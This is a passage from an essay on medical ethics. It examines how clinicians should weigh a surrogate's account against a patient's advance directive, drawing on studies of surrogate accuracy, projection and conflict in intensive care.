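The proposal is less clear about what happens to a directive. Known preferences are part of the evidence, and Sulmasy and Snyder still turn first to substituted judgment where it is possible. But they contrast their approach with "interpreting a text", which suggests that a written refusal should be considered but isn't binding. If so, a doctor and a daughter who both want to treat Ruth could agree that treatment serves her real interests and go ahead despite her refusal. Sulmasy and Snyder could reply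 that two people must reach the judgment and base it on Ruth's values, including whatever led her to refuse. That offers some protection against a daughter acting alone, but not much if the doctor would rather avoid a fight. The method seems best suited to patients who left no clear instruction or who gave leeway.

*Surrogate model focuses on substituted interests* reported that the model's proposers cautioned that whether it serves patients' values better, or relieves surrogates of unnecessary burdens, "will need to be studied". How a clinician frames the conversation probably matters too. *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness*, a systematic review, concludes that asking what a patient would have wanted prompts surrogates to recall past statements, asking who the patient is prompts them to describe her character, and asking about her relationships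 brings out what matters to the people around her. A daughter might describe the same woman quite differently in answer to each question, so the review recommends asking all three.

### The family's own stake

The arguments from delegation, interpretation and knowledge all refer back to the patient. In *What About the Family?*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1990) makes a more radical argument. He objects that the ethics of patient autonomy ignores the interests of relatives, although treatment decisions can change their lives too. He holds that those interests are legitimate and that patients have a duty to protect their families from the effects of their illness. On this view, a surrogate who considers how a decision will affect her own life is not necessarily abusing her position.

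Hardwig has a point when a patient asks for a great deal. Suppose a man has directed that doctors always keep him alive at home, and his wife has given up her job and spent their savings to make it possible. It seems unreasonable to tell her that her exhaustion is irrelevant. Hyun (2003), in *Conceptions of Family-Centered Medical Decisionmaking and Their Difficulties*, describes the general complaint that the prevailing ethic lets a patient neglect the drastic effects of his medical choices on his relatives.

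Critics doubt that this justifies giving relatives a say over the treatment itself. *The Family in Medical Decisionmaking* (1993) argues that neither fairness nor the value of community justifies extending decision-making authority to a competent patient's family. Hardwig's defenders could reply that an incapacitated patient can no longer take her family into account, so someone must do it for her. But she could have done so when she wrote her directive, and perhaps she did. Her relatives will also usually be the ones estimating how heavily her care burdens them, with nobody present to challenge their estimate.

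The argument supports limiting what a patient can demand better than it supports overriding what she refused. The exhausted wife is asking for relief from a burden. A daughter who wants her mother on a ventilator because she can't bear to lose her is asking doctors to do something to her mother's body, against her mother's instruction and partly for her own sake. The daughter's grief matters and staff should treat it with care, but a competent woman could refuse the same ventilator however much her daughter pleaded.

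Many patients want their families' interests to count. NEC advises clinicians that patients may want their surrogates' interests considered, including financial ones, and Ellen explicitly asked for something like that. When a patient has said so, considering her family's interests is part of following her wishes and doesn't need Hardwig's theory to justify it. If Ruth had told her daughter, "Do whatever you can live with", then what her daughter can live with would be part of what Ruth wanted. Without a remark like that, the daughter's strongest grounds are still what Ruth meant by her form and what Ruth said last year.

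## How well do surrogates know the patient's wishes, and do they follow them?

Ruth's daughter is relying on what she knows about her mother. She might be mistaken about what Ruth wanted, or she might know and ask for something else. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems in its definition of a well-prepared pair. The relative understands the patient's values and preferences for the end of life, and is willing to carry them out as well as she can, even if she dislikes them. Researchers have studied whether relatives understand these preferences much more than whether they are willing to follow them, and most of what is known about their understanding comes from one kind of experiment.

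### How accurate are surrogates?

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient what she wants, so they ask people who still have capacity to imagine having lost it. The patient reads about an illness and says whether she would want a particular treatment. Her surrogate reads the same scenario separately and predicts her answer. The surrogate's accuracy is the share of predictions that match. In a scenario that Shalowitz and colleagues reproduce, the patient has had a major stroke and has been in a coma on a breathing machine for a few months, and her doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake. The question is whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

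The 68% figure comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by the same three researchers. They pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment. Surrogates predicted the patient's wishes wrongly in about a third of cases, and several studies found that physicians did worse.

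Whether 68% is good depends on what someone would score without knowing the patient. On a yes-or-no question, tossing a coin gives 50%. But suppose 70% of patients refuse a treatment, and surrogates who know nothing about their own patient also answer "refuse" 70% of the time. They will match in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Someone who answered "refuse" every time would match in 70%. So a score of 68% could reflect a fair amount of knowledge if patients were evenly divided, but hardly any if most wanted the same thing.

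Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means surrogates did no better than chance, and 1 means they were always right. An accuracy of 68% gives a kappa of 0.36 if chance agreement is 50%, and 0.24 if it is 58%.

Correcting for chance agreement can greatly change how accurate surrogates appear. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patients considered whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their surrogates predicted the answers. The surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who predicted "yes" was almost certain to be right. Of the five patients who would have refused it, the surrogates identified one. Chance agreement was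 about 95%, and kappa was only 0.18. Whether a surrogate knows the patient's wishes or is guessing matters mainly for the few patients who want something unusual, and surrogates can get nearly all of those patients wrong even when their overall accuracy is high.

Later work has not changed the figure much. Clayton and colleagues reviewed studies of surrogates that included dementia or other cognitive impairment and found a median accuracy of 71%, with about half the results between 64% and 75%. The lowest and highest results, 33% and 100%, both came from a single experiment with 14 pairs. In a United Kingdom study of 60 pairs, accuracy averaged only 39%.

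Everyone in these experiments answered questions about hypothetical illnesses. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they have to take in medical facts while frightened and grieving. That seems likely, though real surrogates can also get help that the experiments rule out, such as by asking the doctor what recovery would involve, calling relatives, or looking for a letter from the patient.

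### Does knowing the patient better help?

There is modest evidence that close relatives know a patient's wishes better than distant ones do. People tend to assume this, and the order in which the law ranks default surrogates depends partly on it. In a study of 249 couples that Clayton and colleagues include, wives predicted their husbands' choices with 74% accuracy and husbands predicted their wives' with 69%, compared with 70% and 59% in the scenario about Alzheimer's disease. Another study, of 202 pairs, found that spouses predicted the patient's answers better than adult children did, and that surrogates from families with little conflict did better than others. A third linked accuracy to a secure attachment style, which roughly means being comfortable with closeness.

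A larger and more recent survey, *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over with those of their partners. Wives did no better than husbands at predicting treatment choices, and neither age nor education made a difference. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% of respondents gave their partner's exact answer. Accuracy was highest on whether the partner would want to forgo life-prolonging measures if doctors thought recovery of capacity unlikely. But about 95% of the sample wanted to forgo them, so assuming that everyone did would probably have been more accurate than the partners' predictions.

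More than 80% of the Swiss respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. On three questions about medical treatment, those who felt they knew their partner's wishes very well got about half a question more right, on average, than those who said they did not. But many of the confident respondents were still wrong, including 42% who misjudged how much their partner cared about choosing where to die. A surrogate's confidence is therefore only weak evidence that they know what the patient would want.

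*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* found that surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned by law. Perhaps that is because most people appoint the spouse or child whom the law would have chosen anyway, so studies compare much the same relatives. People also appoint surrogates for reasons unrelated to prediction. They may want the daughter who will stand up to a surgeon, or the son who lives ten minutes away. Khaleghparast and colleagues note that surrogates of people with heart failure were often unaware of the patient's treatment preferences. Ruth's appointment of her daughter gives doctors a good reason to listen to the daughter first, but it is only weak evidence that the daughter is right about what Ruth would want.

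The evidence on whether earlier conversations help is more divided. The 2006 review found that surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't, but Clayton and colleagues count five studies in which planning or discussion was associated with better predictions. Daniel Sulmasy led the most informative one, a 1998 study of 300 pairs. The odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken with the surrogate *in detail* about end-of-life care. If surrogates who hadn't had such a talk were right 60% of the time, those who had would be right about 74% of the time.

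Two studies of 2,750 couples found no such benefit. In the first, spouses were less likely to say they didn't know when the patient had discussed their preferences with someone, but they were no less likely to be wrong. Some spouses apparently gave a wrong answer when they would otherwise have said they didn't know. In the second, informal conversations did not improve accuracy either.

The findings may conflict partly because people count different things as a conversation. "We've talked about it" can mean an hour spent going through treatments one by one or a remark on the drive home from a funeral. Sulmasy's team asked how detailed the conversations were, which may be why they found an effect. But couples who talk in detail may also be more alike, or more attentive to each other, and might have predicted each other's wishes well without the talk.

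Patients and surrogates do not even reliably agree on what planning the patient has done. In a study of 350 pairs, also in Clayton and colleagues' review, patient and surrogate agreed on whether the patient had taken part in a given planning activity only 75% of the time on average, though both were competent and presumably honest. Ruth's doctors have an account of a conversation from only one of the two people who were there, so they cannot compare it with the other's.

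### Trials that tried to improve accuracy

The best-known test of whether conversation makes surrogates more accurate is *Advance directives as acts of communication*, by Peter Ditto and colleagues (2001), which enrolled 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen. Some surrogates predicted the patient's choices unaided. Others first read a directive the patient had just completed, covering either specific medical scenarios or general values, and half of these surrogates also discussed it with the patient. None of these four versions significantly improved accuracy in any illness scenario or for any treatment. Where the patient had no earlier directive, the discussions did make both patient and surrogate feel that the surrogate understood the patient's wishes better.

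A smaller trial in Portugal had more encouraging but inconclusive results. Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022), in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, studied 58 palliative care patients, each with a caregiver whom the patient had named as surrogate. The patients filled in Portugal's official directive form, and the caregivers did the same on the patients' behalf. Each pair then spent 40 to 50 minutes with a doctor, with half the pairs discussing the patient's answers and the other half discussing the patient's symptoms. A month later the caregivers completed the form again.

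Agreement rose on eight of the twelve items among pairs who had discussed the directive, and on three among the others. Agreement on refusing resuscitation rose from 72% to 83% with the discussion and fell from 66% to 62% without it. Average agreement across all twelve items rose from about 70% to 77% with the discussion and fell from 72% to 69% without it. None of these changes was statistically significant, but with 29 pairs in each group, only a large effect would have been. The results are therefore consistent with either a useful benefit or no benefit.

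Clayton and colleagues describe larger gains in small studies. In one, surrogates made better predictions after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. In another, every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. But that experiment had 14 pairs and offered only three choices. A 2022 study used videos of 36 nursing-home residents describing their preferences. Relatives and staff matched the residents' preferences 58% of the time in one intervention group, 66% in the other, and 43% in the control group.

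The trials give no support to the idea that a surrogate who has read the patient's directive and talked it over with her can be relied on to predict what she would choose. Talking may still help, because a single session arranged by a researcher is a poor imitation of how families learn about each other. In one set of interviews, 23 people caring for a relative with dementia described learning the relative's wishes over many years, through what the researchers called "ordinary everyday conversations". Randomized trials can't test the effect of such conversations, because researchers can't assign families to have them for decades.

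### Projection

When surrogates misjudge what a patient would want, they often choose what they would want for themselves. Psychologists call this projection. It need not be selfish or even conscious. If a man doesn't know whether his wife would want a feeding tube, he may naturally start by asking whether he would want one, and this will often give the right answer if the two of them are alike.

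That makes projection hard to detect in real couples. A husband's prediction may resemble his own preference because he is projecting, or because he and his wife want the same thing. An experiment with invented patients avoids this problem because respondents have no relationship with them. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, asked 1,445 US adults what an unconscious 85-year-old's spouse should choose. When the patient had dementia and had left no indication of their wishes, 11% of respondents who wanted only comfort care for themselves recommended life-extending treatment, compared with 51% of those who would want such treatment for themselves even if they could never live independently again. Both groups read the same stories, so the difference came from the respondents.

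Surrogates mostly do not intend to let their own wishes influence the decision. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020), Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney found that people believed decisions for their partner should respect the partner's wishes but could not entirely set their own aside. The paper also suggests that some errors come from the surrogate's attitude to risk. For example, two people might agree on what the patient values but disagree on whether a one-in-ten chance of recovery is worth a month in intensive care.

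Experience with serious illness can make surrogates' predictions less accurate. In Sulmasy's 1998 study, the odds of predicting correctly for surrogates who had experience with life-sustaining treatments were 0.41 times those of other surrogates. One explanation is that such experience gives people strong opinions of their own. *Personal End-of-Life Healthcare Preferences Among Bereaved Surrogates to People With Dementia* (Bloom and Siedlecki, 2025) compared 295 bereaved surrogates with 697 people who had never been surrogates. In three scenarios, about memory loss and feeding, pneumonia, and a feeding tube, the bereaved surrogates were less likely to choose the most aggressive treatment for themselves. A son who watched his father die badly on a ventilator has learned something true about ventilators, but not necessarily what his mother would want.

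### When the patient has left a directive

Most accuracy studies ask surrogates to guess wishes they haven't read. In a dispute over a directive, the patient's wish is written down and the surrogate usually knows it, so what matters is whether she will follow it. The experiments by Nicholas and colleagues address that more directly than any other available evidence.

In the first, run in June 2021, every story concerned an 85-year-old hospitalized with a sudden, severe illness such as a heart attack. Each respondent read three versions, in which the patient had dementia but was physically healthy, had dementia and was permanently bedridden, or was bedridden with a sound mind. The researchers randomly varied whether the patient had written a directive asking for life-extending treatment or one asking for comfort care, had thought about it and remained unsure, or had never considered it. Respondents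 then chose between life-extending treatment and comfort care.

Respondents recommended life-extending treatment for 65% of patients with physical impairment alone, but for only about a third of patients with dementia, whether or not they were also bedridden. A directive changed these recommendations substantially. For patients with dementia, 90.8% of respondents would follow a directive asking for comfort care and 72.5% would follow one asking for life extension. For patients with only physical impairment, 76.9% would follow a directive asking for comfort care and 92.2% would follow one asking for life extension. So respondents were most willing to overrule a directive when they thought its request made no sense for a patient in that condition.

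A second experiment, published in JAMA Network Open in October 2026, surveyed nearly 6,000 US adults. Each respondent read one story about a patient with dementia and one about a patient without it, and all the patients had depended on others for daily care before they fell ill (Psychiatric News, *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients*, 2026). Respondents endorsed life-sustaining treatment in 21.5% of the dementia stories and 39.8% of the others. The table compares the results by type of directive, as reported in Pieters's *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2026), with those of the first experiment. Its two comfort-care figures for the second experiment are the shares of responses that did not recommend life-sustaining treatment.

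| Patient's condition | What the directive asked for | Followed it, 2021 survey | Followed it, 2026 publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | Comfort care | 90.8% | 92.4% |
| Dementia | Life-sustaining treatment | 72.5% | 41.0% |
| No dementia | Comfort care | 76.9% | 85.6% |
| No dementia | Life-sustaining treatment | 92.2% | 66.3% |

In both experiments, respondents were least likely to follow a directive when a patient with dementia had asked for life-sustaining treatment. The size of the effect is less certain. Among patients who had made that request, Psychiatric News reports a gap of 18.6 percentage points between those with and without dementia, while the percentages in Pieters's account give a gap of 25 points. For patients without dementia, respondents in the first experiment were more likely to follow requests for treatment than requests for comfort, while those in the second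 were more likely to follow requests for comfort. The patients in the second experiment had all been dependent before admission, which may have made treatment look less worthwhile.

The second experiment also suggests that respondents treated a directive as one consideration to add to their own view of the patient's life, when it was an instruction that should have replaced that view. With no directive, they recommended life-sustaining treatment for 15.6% of patients with dementia and 38.9% of the others. A directive requesting treatment raised those figures by 25 and 27 percentage points. Respondents therefore gave the request about the same weight in both cases, but they started from a much lower point when the patient had dementia, and most still opposed treatment for those patients.

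Respondents projected their own preferences less when the patient had a directive. In the first experiment, the gap between respondents most and least inclined toward treatment was 40 points when a patient with dementia had left no indication of her wishes. It fell to about 18 points when she had requested life extension and 11 when she had requested comfort care. Respondents with personal experience were again less likely to follow the patient's request. Those who mentioned experience with dementia or end-of-life decisions when explaining their answers followed a request for life extension in 47% of dementia cases, compared with 74% for everyone else. One person wrote that three grandparents had had dementia and "I wouldn't want to live like that".

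The respondents were members of the public judging short stories about strangers, not surrogates. They had no shared history with the patient, no grief, and nobody to answer to afterwards. The stories in the second experiment did not mention how likely the patient was to survive, how severe the dementia was, or whether the patient had been enjoying life. A respondent who assumed the patient was miserable would naturally hesitate to prolong that misery. A wife who had promised her husband that she would keep him alive might behave quite differently.

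But the respondents can't have misremembered what the patient wanted, because it was in the story. Those who recommended the opposite decided that the patient's wish should not prevail. Some may agree with Dresser that the patient's present interests count for more. Others may have assumed, as the researchers suggest, that nobody with dementia can have a good life.

People's own explanations are consistent with this. Goldberg, Macis and colleagues (2025), in *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey*, analyzed 3,931 written comments from a survey of 6,109 adults by the same research group. Some people insisted on following the patient's written wishes. Many others reasoned from their own values or their families' experiences. One explained her choice by writing, "Quality of life is extremely important to me".

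Experienced surrogates sometimes reject the patient's wishes as the standard for their decisions. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 of them about algorithms that predict what a patient would want. Five would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Training surrogates who decide this way to predict better would not change their decisions. A major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made.

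Ruth's daughter is an exception to the pattern in the experiments. She wants to treat a woman with dementia who refused treatment in her directive. Only 9.2% of respondents in the first experiment recommended that, and only 16% did even among those who would always want life-extending treatment for themselves. Ruth left the kind of directive that people follow most readily. A patient who had asked for life-sustaining treatment "always" would have more reason to worry that her surrogate would not follow her directive.

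### What happens in intensive care

Evidence from real hospitals is harder to interpret because researchers cannot randomly assign directives to patients. Before their first experiment, Nicholas and colleagues linked a large survey of older Americans to Medicare records. Patients with dementia received less aggressive care near the end of life than patients without it, and directives were associated with less aggressive care in some circumstances. Outcomes were similar whether a spouse, children or a mixture of relatives made the decisions, which is another reason to give kinship little weight. The researchers turned to invented patients because they could not tell from the records whether families had asked for less treatment or doctors had offered less.

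The sociologist Susan Shapiro instead spent more than two years observing doctors and families making decisions in two intensive care units of an American teaching hospital. She described this work in the article *Do Advance Directives Direct?* (2015) and the book *Speaking for the Dying* (2019). She found that directives seldom influenced what happened, and that patients who had them were treated much like patients who did not.

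This does not mean that surrogates routinely defied directives they had read. A directive can fail to change a decision because it never reached the unit, because nobody opened it, or because it covered only permanent unconsciousness and the patient was not permanently unconscious. It also makes no visible difference when the surrogate would have asked doctors to stop treatment anyway. Shapiro's work is strong evidence that having a directive does not ensure that it guides decisions, but weaker evidence about why. The work also observed only one hospital, whose practices may not be typical.

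Clinicians, like families, can lose track of what a patient wants. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in several hospitals in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time, and clinicians are responsible for those orders. A surrogate who insists that the record is wrong may therefore be right.

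Surveys of what surrogates consider are less reassuring. In *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication* (2025), 83.5% of physicians named the patient's values as a factor in decisions about life-sustaining treatment, but only 26.7% of surrogates did. Surrogates most often named the patient's age. The physicians may have been giving the answer they were taught, and a daughter who ticks "age" may be considering her father's values if she is thinking of his remark that he didn't want to be kept alive past ninety.

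### How much weight a surrogate's knowledge deserves

An accuracy of 68% is too low to justify letting a surrogate's opinion replace a clear instruction, but that doesn't mean the instruction is nearly always the better guide. Suppose a directive matches what the patient would choose now 80% of the time, a surrogate's prediction does so 68% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, the directive will be right and the surrogate wrong in 0.80 × 0.32 = 25.6% of cases. The surrogate will be right and the directive wrong in 0.20 × 0.68 = 13.6%. So when the two disagree, the directive is right about 65% of the time. If directives match only 70% of the time, the figure falls to about 52%.

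The 80% and 70% are plausible guesses. Most studies of how preferences change find that more than 70% stay the same, and that refusals of treatment are more stable than requests for it. The assumption that the errors are unrelated is more doubtful. Surrogates who challenge a directive are also not typical surrogates. A daughter who has read her mother's refusal and still objects may know something important that the form leaves out, or she may be unable to face losing her mother, and doctors can't tell which from an average.

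Specific things the daughter knows about Ruth's wishes can help the doctors. She is Ruth's daughter, they were close, and Ruth chose her. Each of these facts makes it somewhat more likely that she understands her mother, but the studies find small or inconsistent benefits from each, and none of them concerns ventilators. It would help more to hear that last March, after a neighbor came home from intensive care, Ruth said she would put up with a breathing machine for a couple of weeks if it might get her back to her own room. That statement concerns the decision the doctors have to make, and it is more recent than the form. The doctors can also ask whether anyone else heard it, whether Ruth understood what the neighbor went through, and whether the daughter mentioned it to anyone before Ruth fell ill.

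The trials do not prove that doctors should prefer this kind of evidence. Ditto's surrogates had read the patient's own answers about specific illnesses and still predicted no better. But they were predicting answers across nine illness scenarios and four treatments, and a specific conversation loses most of its value when applied to cases it wasn't about. A remembered statement about this treatment in this condition requires much less extrapolation. Its main weakness is that the surrogate may have misheard it, reshaped it to fit her own hopes, or invented it. The research on projection gives doctors a reason to ask what she would want for herself before asking what her mother wanted.

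The calculation also treats Ruth's directive as only a forecast of what she would choose today. On Dworkin's view it is a decision, and a daughter who could predict her mother's choices perfectly would still have no right to reverse it unless Ruth had changed her mind while she was able to. Dresser would reply that a perfect prediction of what the former Ruth would choose is irrelevant. Neither would give the daughter authority just for knowing Ruth well. Any leeway she has comes from Ruth, and surveys suggest that many patients would grant it even knowing that relatives make mistakes. Without that leeway, the daughter's knowledge is evidence of what Ruth meant and whether she changed her mind, and the doctors should give it as much weight as its details support.

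## How should clinicians settle a particular case?

Ruth's doctors may have only a few hours to decide how much to rely on her daughter's account, and they can't count on official guidance. Healio (2024) reported that when an agent disagreed with a directive, Michigan clinicians consulted their ethics and legal departments and found that guidelines, where they exist, vary between states.

The most detailed practical guide is *When Previously Expressed Wishes Conflict With Best Interests*, by three physicians (Smith, Lo and Sudore, 2013). It proposes five questions for a doctor to work through with the surrogate. *Advance care planning in dementia*, a later set of recommendations, suggests these questions to professionals and families.

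### Five questions for the bedside

| Question | Answer that favors the directive | Answer that favors present best interests |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an emergency that leaves no time to deliberate? | Yes, and there is a clear medical order, such as "do not resuscitate" | No, or there is no clear order |
| Given the patient's values and goals, will the benefits outweigh the burdens? | Benefits are weak or unlikely, burdens heavy or likely | Benefits are strong and likely, burdens light and unlikely |
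| How well does the directive fit the situation? | Well | Poorly |
| How much leeway did the patient give the surrogate? | None | Some |
| How well does the surrogate represent the patient's best interests? | Poorly, or she represents her own | Well |

In an emergency, what staff should do depends on whether the patient has a medical order or only a directive. An order tells staff what to do, while a directive may need interpreting, which nobody can do while a patient's heart has stopped. Many US states have a form, called a POLST, that turns a patient's wishes into orders for ambulance crews. Without a clear order or an immediate, unambiguous answer from the surrogate, Smith and colleagues would have doctors start resuscitation and deliberate later.

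Smith and colleagues illustrate the other questions with Ms. Stevens, an invented 85-year-old with moderate Alzheimer's disease who has probably broken her hip. Her directive asks for comfort care only and no transfer to a hospital. Her doctor thinks surgery might control her pain better than hospice care and let her walk in the garden again. Ms. Stevens had made her decision after a friend with Alzheimer's disease spent a week on a ventilator before dying, and she had never thought about a broken hip. Smith and colleagues conclude that surgery could be justified because it serves the comfort she was trying to protect. If she had begged her daughter never to send her back to the hospital "no matter what is happening to me", they would accept hospice care in the nursing home.

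Their second patient, Mr. Jones, is 42 and dying of lung cancer. He asked for life-sustaining treatment but gave his wife leeway. He had wanted as much time as possible with her and their children, but he will not recover enough to be with them. Smith and colleagues would let his wife stop treatment. If his request had come from a deep religious belief and he had given no leeway, they would continue treatment.

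Mr. Jones's case shows a flaw in the framework's published chart, which lists weak benefits as a reason to follow the directive. That makes sense when the directive refuses treatment, but when it requests treatment, weak benefits are a reason to depart from it. Smith and colleagues use them that way in this case. *Advance Directives* (Talebreza and Widera, 2015) avoids the problem by treating weak benefits as a reason against the treatment, whatever the directive says.

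### Where the framework departs from a strict statute

The questions about benefits and about how well the surrogate represents the patient's interests both count even when an instruction plainly applies. Neither the 2023 act nor Ontario's statute allows them to count in that case. *Ethical failings of CPSO policy and the health care consent act* criticizes the Ontario rule for ignoring the patient's current medical situation and whether she understood what she was wishing for.

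Suppose Ms. Stevens had foreseen a broken hip, refused surgery for it, and given her daughter no leeway to depart from that refusal. But surgery is likely to help, and her daughter is devoted to her. The framework has no rule for weighing these considerations against each other. Smith and colleagues did not want a "simplistic algorithm", but they require a "compelling reason", based on the patient's known values and goals, to override a directive that gives no leeway. A doctor who is eager to operate may be too quick to conclude that such a reason exists.

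A case from Talebreza and Widera shows how loosely the framework can be applied. Their patient, L.S., is 70, unconscious and on a ventilator, with advanced lung disease, pneumonia and kidney failure. Seven years earlier, when he was highly functional, he had asked for life-sustaining treatment, and he did not indicate any leeway in following that request. They suggest that the directive may fit poorly because he was healthier when he wrote it. But most people are healthier when they write a directive than when doctors need it, so this reasoning would weaken most directives. Their better argument is that L.S. might have valued living independently at home more than survival. His wife would need evidence of that, because stopping treatment would probably end his life.

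The framework works better if doctors ask the questions in a different order. Once they have dealt with any emergency, they should ask whether the instruction fits the situation, and then whether the patient gave the surrogate leeway to depart from it. If the instruction fits and she gave no leeway, doctors should not override it just because the benefits of doing so outweigh the burdens. If it fits poorly, or she gave leeway, benefits and burdens become central. The surrogate's motives matter throughout because they affect how far doctors can rely on the surrogate's account.

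Someone who agrees with Dresser would object that this lets an old form decide what happens to a contented patient. The moral objection is serious, but the 2023 act does not allow for it. Other states differ. Mark Navin, a clinical ethicist in Michigan, told the medical writer Stacey Kusterbeck that in his state even a clear document does not override the authority of a surrogate the patient chose.

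### Professional guidance and clinicians' own values

The American Medical Association (AMA) is closer to the strict statutes. Its code also keeps best interests as a last resort. The code's opinion *Advance directives* says doctors must check whether the patient's condition meets the thresholds in her directive and help the surrogate carry out her wishes. If the surrogate and the directive still conflict, the doctor should seek help from an ethics committee or similar body. This gives doctors a procedure but leaves the committee to decide whether the surrogate or the directive should prevail.

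Some clinical ethicists would give surrogates more discretion. In *Navigating ethical conflicts between advance directives and surrogate decision-makers' interpretations* (2016), Bruce, Bibler and colleagues argue that overriding a living will can be ethically preferable to following it strictly, though they call this argument controversial.

Any approach that weighs benefits must also account for the values of the people weighing them. In *Surrogate Wars*, Fiester (2024) argues that many clinicians share a "best interest values" hierarchy, which they mistake for a neutral view of what is good for patients. This hierarchy includes the beliefs that death can be better than continued existence, that merely prolonging life does not justify burdensome treatment, and that a good death happens outside intensive care. Fiester contrasts it with the "life-continuation" values of families who think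 that life is always worth preserving and that only God should decide when it ends.

Fiester describes this hierarchy to criticize it, not to recommend it for settling cases. The evidence that clinicians hold it comes largely from case reports and quotations, so it does not show how many do. There is stronger evidence that many patients disagree with it. In a 2013 Pew survey that Fiester cites, 35% of US adults said they would want doctors to do everything possible even if they had an incurable disease and were in great pain.

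This should make Ruth's doctors cautious about their own view of life with dementia. But it doesn't support her daughter's case much, because Ruth wrote the refusal herself. Doctors who follow it are imposing their values only if they apply it to a situation she did not describe.

### How often conflict arises, and what doctors say they would do

Conflict is common in intensive care, though estimates depend on who is asked and what counts as conflict. *Conflict in intensive care units* (Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 323 units in 24 countries in which 71.6% of staff reported a conflict in the previous week, including conflicts among staff. In research that asked about particular patients, physicians identified conflict in 27.8% of cases and surrogates in 42.3%. Fiester cites one study that found conflict in 48% of cases where clinicians were considering limiting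 life-sustaining treatment, and another in which the physician or the surrogate reported conflict in 63% of admissions.

None of these figures is a count of disputes over directives. Fiester thinks most conflicts between clinicians and surrogates arise when there is no directive, or when the surrogate is defending a patient's written request for treatment. If so, Ruth's case would be unusual. But ethicists at a hospital network in Indianapolis told Kusterbeck that they had recently seen many families ask for aggressive care that the patient had refused. Both accounts could be right, since ethicists mainly see the cases that others could not resolve.

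In a study that Jabaley and colleagues cite, poor communication accounted for 44% of conflicts between staff and families, the same share as disagreements over life-sustaining treatment. When poor communication is the cause, some families may not be rejecting the patient's wishes.

*Physician perspectives and compliance with patient advance directives* (Burkle, Mueller and colleagues, 2012) reports a Mayo Clinic survey of physicians attending two medical courses. In one scenario, a 68-year-old man with leukemia and kidney failure has recently signed a directive refusing resuscitation and intubation. His heart stops, and his wife demands that doctors disregard the directive. Of the 388 respondents, 74% said they would probably honor it, 17% said they probably would not, and the rest were unsure.

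The directive's wording and the medical situation seem to have mattered more than the wife's demand. In another story, a man whose directive expressed a wish to "pass away in peace" developed a sudden, treatable heart rhythm problem. Only 41% would honor that directive, even though no relative objected. Hesitating was reasonable, because a wish for a peaceful death is not clearly a refusal of treatment that might restore health.

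Fear of being sued was important to 53% of respondents to the story about the wife, and 52% of the whole sample thought it legally safer to keep someone alive against his will than to let him die by mistake. Some court decisions support that view. Burkle and colleagues describe an Ohio case in which staff used a defibrillator to revive a patient who had refused such treatment. He later had a stroke, and the court would not award damages merely because the treatment had prolonged his life.

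The survey probably overstates how often doctors resist families in practice. Only 41% of those invited replied, eight respondents specialized in intensive care, and all respondents were considering a hypothetical wife's demand.

### What each step can settle

Clinicians usually try to resolve a conflict informally before asking anyone outside the care team to intervene. They should start by checking whether the directive applies. Trevor Bibler, who directs ethics consultation at Baylor College of Medicine, told Kusterbeck about families who think doctors violated a directive by using life support, although the patient had refused it only in a terminal or irreversible condition. Other families resist a directive that does apply because nobody has told them plainly that the patient is dying. A clear explanation of the prognosis may end either dispute.

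It may also reveal a real problem of interpretation. A woman with diabetes had written "no dialysis", then developed kidney failure from amyloidosis, an unrelated disease. Her doctors thought dialysis might help, but neither they nor her family could easily tell whether she had meant to refuse it always or only for the effects of diabetes.

If the instruction applies, clinicians should ask the surrogate what the patient said or did that supports departing from it. Asking "What do you want us to do?" invites the surrogate to state her own wish. Jordan Potter, who directs ethics at the Indianapolis network, thinks it inappropriate to override a directive solely because the surrogate wants to, and would set a "fairly high" threshold of evidence. Sarah Russe, who manages clinical ethics consultation at Northwestern Memorial Hospital, would consider a departure if the patient had not understood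 the document, her health had changed significantly, or the patient had told the surrogate that she had changed her mind. Clinicians should be careful about treating a change in health as a reason to depart, because patients often write directives for that event.

Potter has occasionally supported an override, mostly when families wanted less treatment than the directive requested. One man with advanced dementia had a living will, written before his diagnosis, that asked for artificial nutrition. He had pulled out three feeding tubes. His wife explained that he had meant a short period of feeding after surgery, and elsewhere in the document he had said he did not want machines to sustain his life. The ethics team agreed to hospice care. Her explanation was persuasive because it reconciled two statements that otherwise conflicted. The pulled tubes suggested that feeding was distressing him,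 but they did not show what he had meant when he signed.

Sometimes the surrogate has no evidence to offer because she is grieving. If Ms. Stevens's daughter had said, "I just can't bear losing my mother", Smith and colleagues would advise the doctor to respond to her grief before discussing what her mother would want, even if that took more than one conversation.

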